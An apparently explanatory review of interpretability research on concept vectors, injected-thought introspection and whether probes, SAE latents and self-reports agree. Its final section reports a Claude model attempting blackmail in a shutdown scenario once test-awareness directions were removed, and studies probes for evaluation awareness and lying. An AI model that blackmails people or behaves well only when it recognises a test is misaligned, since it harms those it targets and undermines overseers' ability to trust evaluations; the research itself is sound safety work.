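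In some of the failures, the vector affected the model's words without leading it to detect the injection. With the "ocean" vector, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. With the "amphitheaters" vector injected in a later layer, it began to deny an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-denial, and then changed its answer.

Detection doesn't seem to require a meaningful vector either. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, but the random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors did. At a suitable strength, it detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals, and the words it gave for them had no discernible pattern.

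### Uncertainty and leakage

*Introspection or entropy?*, a re-examination of the experiment in 14 open-weight models, proposes that two ordinary effects of steering produce the successful reports. First, adding a vector disturbs the activations and makes the model less certain, which weakens its default "no". Second, once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the vector is still active and makes the word for its concept a likely continuation, an effect the post calls "concept leakage".

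Counting yes answers to unrelated questions may miss the first effect, because an answer's score can rise a lot while the answer stays unlikely, as with "aquariums" during copying. Let *d* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and suppose an injection raises *d* by 3 for every question. If *d* started at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", the model would still almost always answer no, but it would answer yes half the time to a question where *d* started at −3.

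*Introspection or entropy?* therefore compares changes in *d*. On average, injection raised *d* about as much for factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts. The average difference was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.16), but the differences for individual models ranged from −2.8 to +4.1, so the average doesn't rule out that some models detect injections.

A second test gives clearer evidence that models do not detect specific concepts. Models were asked whether they detected a thought about oceans while a vector for either oceans or a very different concept was added. No model shifted significantly more towards yes when the vector matched the question.

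*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the shifts for detection and factual questions were almost identical in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two sets of shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by about 0.01 on average. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in this model and cautions that larger models may differ.

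However, Llama could answer other questions about the injections. When Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences, the model identified the right sentence with up to 88% accuracy. When they added it to two sentences at different strengths, the model identified the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't explain these results. The model can use information about where an injection occurred and how strong it was, but these experiments don't test whether it can use information about the concept injected.

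### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, distinguished detecting an added concept from identifying it. They tested two large open-weight models using 821 concepts. The rates in the table exclude incoherent answers, and the ranges show how the rates varied across the layers where they added the vector.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
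|---|---|---|
| Claims a detection | 4% to 54% | 4% to 32% |
| Also names the right concept | 1% to 14% | 1% to 13% |
| Claims a detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with the same Llama model. But its trials used only two concepts and a lower-precision version of the model, so the larger experiment is better evidence.

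Lederman and Mahowald argue that if detecting an injection gave a model some access to its content, the model's wrong guesses should be related to the injected concept, such as "cheese" when they injected "milk". Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models. This is good evidence that the models often detect an injection without having access to its content. It is weaker evidence about the correct answers, because a model might have full access to the concept on some trials and none on others.

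Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments relevant to the correct answers. In the first, they had the model acknowledge the instructions with the concept's word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, they stopped adding the vector at the end of the question. Detection in Qwen hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the vector was added at layer 50 or later. In the third, they measured when the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

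For later layers, these results fit leakage well, since the vector seems to bring out its word only after being applied for some of the answer. They fit less well for layers 20 to 40, where stopping the vector early did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. There, the activations over the prompt must have retained enough information about the concept for Qwen to mention it.

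It is also unclear whether a model that says it detects an injected thought has actually detected one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim another model had received an injection as to claim it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said in 29% of answers that it felt as if it had hands, though it claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injections. Even when the prompt offered "textual manipulation" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, without monitoring their internal states. On that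 interpretation, only the model's naming of the concept, and not its correct detection of an injection, can support a vector's label.

### Different mechanisms for noticing and naming

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looks for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce each kind of answer. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, so the model only had to supply the word. Detection was most common when they added the vector in the middle layers, while naming kept improving towards the later layers.

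They also found components, which they call gates, that promote a default answer of "no". Many other components respond to the injected vector and suppress the gates, which allows the model to say "yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while naming fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The two abilities therefore depend on largely different mechanisms.

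But detection is not completely unrelated to words. For each concept *c*, the researchers measured how strongly its vector *v* raises the score of its own word:

$$\text{verbalizability}(c) = \max_t \; v_c \cdot U_t$$

Here *t* runs over versions of the word, such as "bread" and "Bread", and *U* with subscript *t* is the unembedding row that scores that token. They also subtracted the average vector for concepts the model usually missed from the average for those it usually detected. Concept vectors that extended further along this difference tended to have higher verbalizability, with a rank correlation of 0.605 across 419 concepts.

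This direction explains only part of detection. When the researchers replaced the component of commonly detected vectors along this direction with that of a commonly missed vector, detection fell from 66% to 39%. When they kept that component and replaced the rest, detection fell to 44%. They also ruled out that similarity to the unembedding alone explains detection.

Self-report may therefore favour vectors that map easily to a word. "Bread" is easier to name than a property such as British spelling, even if the model represents both equally well. A correct name is also evidence for only part of the vector, since Gurnee and colleagues found that the small J-space part was responsible for nearly all the naming.

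A failure to report is even weaker evidence about the vector. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Separately, they trained a single extra vector to encourage accurate reports, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. The concept vectors hadn't changed, so many of the earlier failures must have come from how the model answers.

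### Reports that appear only on request

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the best reply to the leakage explanation. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, then wrote the start of its reply for it, claiming that it had detected one. When nothing was injected, the model's most likely guess at the thought was "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, which suggested that the model was taking its answer from that position.

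Researchers tested this by adding the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" during the user's message, but not while the model answered. The model named the injected concept in most trials. It said the word only at the point in its reply where it had to say what the thought was. A constant increase in the word's probability can't explain that timing.

Because the reply already claimed a detection, this experiment tests whether the model can name the concept, not whether it notices it. The timing may also have a simpler explanation, since the model had to name a thought only at the end of the reply and the word "lightning" would have fit in few earlier places. A stricter control would ask about something other than a thought but still leave room for any word.

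Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran a control of this kind in models that process images as well as text. They added a concept vector while Gemma 3 27B answered questions about a plain grey image. When they asked about injected thoughts, the model detected the injection and gave the concept's exact word in 31.3% of trials. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave that word in only 3.3%. The vector, layer and strength were the same, so a general push towards the word can't explain the difference. But asking about injected thoughts might make the model more willing to give an unusual answer.

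Gemma was the only one of the six models to show this advantage, although one of the others couldn't follow the control prompt. Gemma also made mistakes about where the concept came from. In 22.7% of trials, it reported the injected concept as the object in the image, and doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. Correct reports almost disappeared when the image showed a real object.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the concept. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so any later information about the concept had to come from what the model had stored while processing it. They asked the model to choose the concept from a numbered list of nine and read its preferences from the layers before the final output.

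Perfectly identifying which of nine equally likely concepts was injected would provide log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues obtained 1.05 bits with a prompt that accurately described the injection and explained how a model might detect it, which is equivalent to narrowing the nine concepts to between four and five. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

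Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them as part of its internal state. This objection matters more for claims about introspection than for validating a vector, because the result still shows that the stored activations contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. However, the signal was strongest a few layers before the output and then weakened, so the model's answers would reveal less of it.

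### Numeric ratings compared with probes

Injection experiments test whether a model can report a concept that researchers have put into it. To test a concept vector's reading, researchers need to compare it with the model's report about a state that arose without steering. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) did this in *Don't Ask* for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, using eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each model and, after every response, separately asked it to rate each state from 0 to 9.

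They judge the rating by how well it follows the probe's average reading over the response before the rating question. This comparison tests the self-reports but not the probes, which they checked separately. Steering along each probe changed responses in the expected way, and responses written under instructions to sound happy, for instance, had higher wellbeing readings than those written under the opposite instructions.

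The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changes for each one-standard-deviation rise in the probe's reading. Each range covers the averages for the four states.

| Where Martorell and Bianchi read the probe | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Over the response before the rating question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| At the start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| At the start of the next ordinary response, without a rating question | −0.02 to 0.04 |
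| At the start of an answer about the length of the previous response | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The rating is only weakly related to the state it is supposed to describe. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe readings fell. The association is stronger after the question, but this is hard to interpret because the activation there also produces the rating and may partly represent the number itself. Asking the question also changed the state the researchers were trying to measure. It moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary response, and a question about length moved it just as much.

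Steering had a clearer effect, with the probe's direction changing the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But in ordinary conversations, the rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only nine combinations, and eight would be expected by chance. So a direction can influence a report even if the report doesn't specifically measure that direction's concept.

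The weak agreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong. The ratings may be poor, or the probes may measure how cheerful or focused a response sounds instead of a state that is still present when the model is asked the question. Martorell and Bianchi's checks can't rule out the second possibility, because they test the probes on what the responses express. Someone who uses the probe to judge the rating can't also count the rating as independent evidence for the probe.

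Injection success doesn't settle the validity of readings either, partly because the injected vectors are large. In the image experiment, Gemma gave its best results when the vector was 20% as long as the activation, and it usually missed vectors half that size. If the original activation is perpendicular to the vector, adding one that is 10% as long gives a cosine of

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.10$$

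A concept could therefore raise the cosine by 0.10 and still go unreported. When a model names an injected concept, particularly after the steering has stopped, this supports the claim that the vector can give the model that content. Showing that a high reading in ordinary text also means the model has that content would require reports that change with the reading when nobody has added the vector. Martorell and Bianchi found that ratings barely change with it.

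## Whether different instruments agree

Martorell and Bianchi's ratings and probes disagreed, and their results can't show which was wrong. Cosines, SAE latents and NLA descriptions come directly from the activations, so they don't depend on how well a model answers questions about itself. If all three gave the same result, that result would be less likely to be an artifact of one method. But a single method can also give different results, because an "aquariums" vector depends on the prompts, tokens and formula used to compute it.

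### One relation in three question formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether vectors for relations between words, such as "opposite of", stay the same when the question format changes. They gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions that were in another language or required translation into one, and multiple-choice questions in English. They made each vector by adding the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token.

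For "function vectors", the paper uses the heads whose outputs did most to restore the right answer when copied into a prompt with scrambled examples. For a more stable kind of vector, it uses heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. The paper calls these "concept vectors", but they are not differences of averages, so a name such as "format-stable vectors" avoids confusion.

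In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different relations in the same type of question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. But function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The format-stable vectors grouped by relation instead, though they still differed somewhat by format. The two kinds of vector came from mostly different attention heads in the models, and at most four heads were in the top 20 for both.

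The difference shows up in steering. In one prompt, Llama had to continue from "salty" after examples of both opposites and French translations. Without steering, it favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability when Opiełka and colleagues added each vector for "opposite of":

| Format used to make the vector | Function vector | Format-stable vector |
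|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors could be nearly perpendicular even if the models represent "opposite of" the same way in each format. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a relation part of length 1, with all the different parts perpendicular to one another. Two relations in one format then have a cosine of 9/10, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 1/10, much as in Llama. Subtracting each format's average over all relations would remove the format part, leaving the same vector for a given relation in both formats. The "aquariums" recipe includes a similar subtraction, so it may be less sensitive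 to format than function vectors are.

The other vectors are stable partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for their consistency across these formats. The steering results are better evidence because they come from separate prompts. But the format-stable vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so a vector that represents a relation consistently may not make the model apply it.

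Results also depend on the token at which a vector is recorded. In the Gemma 3 27B replication, vectors recorded just before the answer barely detected a concept in text that didn't name it, while vectors recorded at the concept's own word did better. A vector could pass this test by responding to associated words, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The original "aquariums" readings used the same method as the vectors that failed.

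### How many stories a stable vector needs

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made a vector for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting an error and hiding it. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres, and each story shared its characters and setting with a story for the other side. Each vector is the average activation for one side's stories minus the average for the other's.

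In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, presenting the same stories in five different prompt formats gave vectors with average cosines of 0.90 to 0.98. This is a milder change than switching to multiple choice, because the activations always came from the words of the story. Other changes had larger effects on the vectors than on their accuracy:

| Difference between the two vectors | Cosine between them | AUROC on new stories |
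|---|---|---|
| Language of the stories | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.997 to 0.999 |
| Genre | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Model that wrote the stories | 0.87 | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Separate samples of 128 stories per side | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.985 to 0.997 |
| Separate samples of 8 stories per side | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

With eight stories per side, a vector already classifies new stories fairly well, but another eight would give a very different vector. Random variation between stories explains this. Let *s* be the length the vector would have with unlimited stories, and let σ² be the average squared length of the noise from one story per side. Averaging over *n* stories divides the squared noise by *n*, and noise from separate samples is nearly perpendicular, so the expected cosine is roughly

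$$\cos \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

The cosines for 8 stories imply cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues measured, but only 0.07 to 0.10 for a single story per side. The recipe for "aquariums" uses one prompt, but its vectors are probably more stable than those from a single story, because short requests with fixed wording vary much less than stories.

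### Masking the most telling words

The matched stories still differ in vocabulary. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier using only words and two-word phrases separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986.

To see how much the vectors depend on such words, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten pairs and replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then made the vectors again in Qwen3-8B. The new vector's cosine with the original was 0.94 to 0.98 in eight of the pairs, 0.91 for "universalism" and 0.78 for "utilitarian push". When they replaced 60 other words instead, the cosine stayed at 0.98 or higher.

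Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that the vectors capture the underlying concept and not only its characteristic vocabulary. The result rules out dependence on a few telltale words in most of these pairs, but the vectors could still depend on vocabulary in general, because a 300-word story has many other words that lean slightly towards one side. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors also change little when a few words change. Making a word-only vector from the masked stories would show how much lexical information remains.

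Two vectors can also differ in an important way despite a high cosine. The J-space part of a "Tell me about" vector is small but produces nearly all of the vector's effect on naming a concept. Removing that part would leave a vector whose cosine with the original is √0.935, or about 0.97. A masked vector with a cosine of 0.96 could therefore have lost most of what connects it to the model's answers.

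The readings partly follow the vocabulary of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues scored words by how strongly they favoured one side of a pair. In Qwen, the correlation between a token's reading and the score of the word at that position fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 by the last. At layer 22 of 36, the reading's correlation with the scores of the preceding words was 0.44. This could mean that the model builds up a concept as it reads, but it is also consistent with lexical priming.

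### Implementation choices in emotion studies

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong compared whole sets of emotion vectors. For each set, Jeong made a table of the cosines between emotions, such as "afraid" and "nervous", and calculated the rank correlation between tables. When five model families used the same method, their tables had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. Changing the method within a single model reduced the agreement far more:

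| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prepared passages or generating stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight details of how the model generates stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numerical precision | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight details include the numbers of prompts and samples, the layer, the token position and what the researcher subtracts. Two researchers could both report extracting emotion vectors from generated stories and still get unrelated tables.

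According to the paper's text, one of the two versions in this comparison used 8-bit precision, but according to a figure caption, both used 16-bit. The caption is probably right, because the text's description would make this the same as the precision comparison, which has much higher correlations.

Noise may explain much of the disagreement. One version used 50 generated texts per emotion, while the other seems to have used one prompt and one sample. If one generated text is as noisy as one of Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, the second version's vectors would be mostly noise. What was subtracted could also matter, as it did for the cosine between pain and fear. Because Jeong changed all eight details together, we can't tell from the results which of them mattered.

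Models could agree closely because they learned similar word associations. Hollowell found that Gemma's token embeddings alone reproduced most of the similarities between emotions.

### Three readings of the same Gemma activations

The Gemma replication also compared instruments across its three prompts ("think", "don't think" and no mention of the concept). The cosine rose with the "think" prompt, but the increase was small compared with the spread of readings for unrelated words.

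For the SAE readings, the researcher selected up to five latents per concept at each of four layers, choosing latents that responded more strongly to the concept's word than to 99 comparison words and responded little to a further set of control words. These latents were active with "think" and almost never with "don't think". The difference was clearest at layer 40 of 62 and nearly absent at layer 16, where the latents mostly responded to particular words.

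The researcher checked only a few of these selections by hand and gave no summary figures, because the automatic selection was unreliable. It sometimes found no latents, and one of the latents it chose for "blood" had the label "ancestry and lineage". SAE latents get their labels only after training. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) first define a concept such as envy, then have a language model write sentences of similar structure with and without it, and train a probe on the pairs. An SAE latent and a probe with the same label may therefore measure somewhat different things.

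For the third instrument, an NLA described the activation at every token of the reply, for 8 concepts and 16 sentences. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100:

| Score | "Think" | "Don't think" | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Highest token in each reply, averaged over replies | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

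When the model was copying a sentence about a sunset while thinking about blood, the description of one token mentioned "a crimson stain". Under the other two prompts, the descriptions of the same token referred to a sentence-completion exercise or a grammar lesson. Every "think" reply had at least one token whose description clearly expressed the concept.

All three instruments give higher readings with "think", so the rise is unlikely to be an accident of one vector. Their agreement doesn't support the researcher's further conclusions that the effect is large and that the cosine is the crudest of the three, because each instrument converts the same change in an activation into a different kind of number.

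A change in an activation can barely affect its cosine with a concept vector and still turn on an SAE latent for that concept. Suppose an activation contains 0.2 units of the "blood" vector with "don't think" and 1.2 with "think", and the rest of the activation is perpendicular to that vector and has length 20. The cosine rises from 0.01 to 0.06, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.28 between vectors for different words in Gemma. But an SAE latent that stays at zero until the concept reaches 1 unit goes from inactive to active.

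The NLA scores have a similar problem, because they measure how clearly a description refers to the concept, not how much of the activation the concept takes up. A small component of the activation could determine which word the NLA writes. The ratio between conditions also depends on how the token scores are summarized. "Think" scores 45 times as high as "don't think" on the average token, but only 9 times as high on the highest-scoring token.

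### Why the instruments are not independent witnesses

All three Gemma instruments could give higher readings for a concept because an activation makes Gemma more likely to output the concept's word, such as "blood". The vectors behind the plotted cosines were computed over that word, and the researcher chose SAE latents by their response to it, using the same comparison words for both. The NLA starts from copies of Gemma, and its output has to be in Gemma's vocabulary. The cosine and SAE readings were both highest where the concept's word could come next.

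In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) built two versions of the J-lens for models that process images, one for the image encoder and one for the language part. Both lenses measure effects on the language part's final layer and rank the same vocabulary of output tokens. If both rank "bicycle" highly for a photograph, the image and the later text processing both contain information that can lead the model to say "bicycle". But neither lens can show whether a direction that promotes the word also represents the concept.

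A simple calculation shows how misleading shared influences can be. Let *C* be the model's use of a concept, *P* its readiness to say the word, and *e* the separate error of each instrument:

$$A = C + P + e_A, \qquad B = C + P + e_B$$

Suppose *C* is the same in every text, *P* has a variance of 1, and each error has a variance of 0.25. The two readings then correlate at 1/1.25, or 0.80, although neither contains information about differences in the model's use of the concept.

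### What convincing agreement would look like

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several properties with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For concept vectors, one could collect texts in which desperation and first-person writing vary independently, then measure both with cosines and with NLA descriptions. The following numbers are invented to illustrate a convincing result:

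| | Cosine: desperation | Cosine: first person | NLA: desperation | NLA: first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cosine: desperation** | 0.90 | | | |
| **Cosine: first person** | 0.10 | 0.92 | | |
| **NLA: desperation** | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.85 | |
| **NLA: first person** | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The diagonal shows how well each measurement agrees with a repeat, such as a vector made from new stories. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists the main criteria. The diagonal should have the highest values. The correlations between two methods for the same property, here 0.75 and 0.78, should be higher than any correlation between different properties, even when both properties are measured with the same method.

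The last comparison can reveal a contaminated vector. In the earlier example, the "desperate" vector gave a reading of *T* + 0.8*N*, where *T* is desperation and *N* is first-person writing. A first-person vector from the same texts would give *N* + 0.8*T*. If the NLA measured both properties perfectly, its desperation score would correlate at 0.78 with the "desperate" reading, slightly higher than in the table. But the two cosine readings would correlate at 0.98 with each other, so they would barely distinguish desperation from first-person writing.

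Real tables are often harder to interpret. *EviDial* (2026) compares five ways of judging whether there is enough information to assess each of nine depression symptoms. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same symptom across methods and 0.31 for different symptoms within a method. Subtracting each participant's average lowered these correlations to 0.62 and −0.07, so general differences between participants had produced much of the overlap between symptoms. *EviDial* cautions that the correlations alone don't confirm construct validity.

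*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) shows that agreement between instruments can depend on which scores are correlated. Two text-analysis tools gave similar psychological profiles for the same post, with an average correlation of 0.71. But for a single trait across posts, the average correlation was only 0.06. Both results are possible if the tools agree that some traits usually score higher than others but disagree about which posts score highest on each trait. The paper attributes the low figure to calibration, but a difference in scale or starting point wouldn't lower a correlation. Two methods could likewise produce similar tables of emotion vectors but agree poorly about how desperate a particular text is.

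The Gemma comparison covers only the part of such a matrix where different instruments measure the same concept, and it compares averages for three prompts. Any measurement that responds to the instruction would put those averages in the same order. Harder tests would be to correlate the instruments across tokens within the "think" replies, or to score the descriptions for concepts the prompt didn't mention.

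A matrix can only reveal confusions among the properties and methods it includes. For "aquariums", one property should therefore be how likely the model is to produce the word, and at least one method should not read the activations. A researcher could let the model continue freely from different points in the text and count how often it produces "aquariums", then separately test whether its answers to other questions depend on the concept.

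## Readings used in safety audits

Safety auditors want to know, for example, whether a model declined to blackmail someone because blackmail is wrong or because it recognised a test, and whether its denial of a hidden goal is a lie. Nobody has told the model what to think about in these cases, so the auditors have no known answer to check a reading against.

### Test awareness and blackmail

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a version of the blackmail test. The top tokens included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about its own shutdown. These could simply be words associated with such emails. The top tokens early in the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional", which are less naturally associated with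 office emails.

To see whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They removed the matching J-lens directions from the middle layers at every token, and ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Normal runs | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
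| The model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

In most runs with the directions removed, the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Test awareness was therefore at most one of its reasons for refusing.

A researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the study objects that the removal may only stop the model from saying certain words. What the model writes early on can affect what it does later, so blackmail could have increased because the model didn't write that the situation was a test, regardless of what it represented.

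The reviewer still expects that some of the effect is real, because the model never attempted blackmail in the normal runs, including about 52 in which it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after the removal, the chance of no attempts in 52 runs would be 0.93⁵², or about 2%. This assumes that those runs were spread evenly over the six versions, which they may not have been. A more direct check would be to block the 28 tokens in the output, leave the activations unchanged, and count the blackmail attempts.

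### Comparing the J-lens with NLA descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues also turned the J-lens into a test-awareness score. It is the average log-probability that the lens gives "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "guitar". They compared it with NLA descriptions at the start of each Claude Opus 4.6 turn in automated audits. Of about 94,000 positions, the NLA method flagged 198 where the description called the situation a test but the model's output did not. The J-lens score separated these from 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

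That is reasonable agreement, but the flagged positions are so rare that the score would be a poor alarm. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that triggered alarms at 5% of the unflagged positions would trigger them at about 44% of the flagged ones. Over the full set, that would mean roughly 4,700 alarms at unflagged positions and 86 at flagged ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would match the NLA method's flags. Some of the other alarms might still be correct, since the NLA descriptions can also be wrong.

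Three further checks mostly gave the expected results. Steering Opus 4.6 towards "test" raised the score on all six sets of evaluations, and steering it towards "ordinary conversation" lowered it. Rewriting evaluation prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The rewriting check is the most useful of the three because it kept the underlying task the same.

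The third check compared evaluations with real use. Twelve of the sixteen evaluation sets scored higher than Anthropic's internal coding sessions, but only ten scored higher than its internal chats. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a chat about a novel could raise the score by making "fictional" more likely, and present the score only as a proof of concept.

### Probes and the format of a test

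Most other studies of test awareness train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests. These also differ in format, since benchmarks are full of multiple-choice questions. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. For the opposite case, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational reasoning test. A standard probe saw only benchmark questions and free-form requests in training, while a "paired" probe saw all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

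| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | 0% | 100% |
| User requests | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's readings depended almost entirely on whether a request was in benchmark format. When another model rewrote requests in academic prose without that format, the probe classified hardly any of them as tests, so formal wording did not explain the readings.

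Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying context. But its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources. The opening line of a dialogue need not indicate a test, so the paired probe's score of 100% looks suspicious. The standard probe's 94.5% is also open to interpretation, because a multiple-choice question is good evidence of a test, wherever its content came from. A model that inferred a test from the format would be aware of being in one in the ordinary sense. The experiment shows that the probe responds to format, but not whether the model infers anything from the format.

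Noël tested 36 combinations of announcements with an identical task and found that the wording affected the scores. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the published type of score, while the way each model responded to each wording accounted for much more. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher or lower for test awareness, and Noël could reproduce both results by changing the wording. A single pair of prompts is therefore not enough to show that one model is more test-aware than another.

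Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe readings with what models said. They derived a direction from the difference between prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated real user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They then gave each model 1,000 of the benchmark questions and had GPT-5.4 judge whether its answers showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no such awareness.

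Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19. That sounds like almost no relation, but the correlation can't be high when nearly all the scores are zero. If a share *p* of answers shows awareness and the reading separates those answers from the rest with an AUROC of *A*, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = (2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

For Qwen3-32B, *p* was 5.3%, so even a perfect probe would have reached a correlation of only 0.39. The measured correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74. A random direction reached a correlation of 0.134 at its best layer, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67, and in four of the six models the random direction did better than the probe. These results support the conclusion that the probe is of little use for predicting when a model will mention a test, though the random baseline is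 stronger evidence for this than the low correlation.

Adding the direction made models mention tests more often, raising the judge's score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The objection to the blackmail experiment applies here too, because a vector made from the word "evaluator" may make a model talk about evaluation without changing what it believes about its situation.

### Truth probes after the negation problem

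Research on lie detection began with probes for true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early set of these probes misclassified negated versions of their training statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence of spurious correlations. For example, a probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could learn only that "Paris" goes with "France". It would then accept the false statement "Paris is not in France" more readily than the true statement "Paris is not in Japan".

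Some researchers now train probes on both affirmative and negated statements, which breaks that link. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether anything else causes errors in these probes and several others. They had models answer factual questions as a neutral assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In a harder version, both the correct and the false answer came after the character's prompt, so the prompt couldn't indicate which answer was correct.

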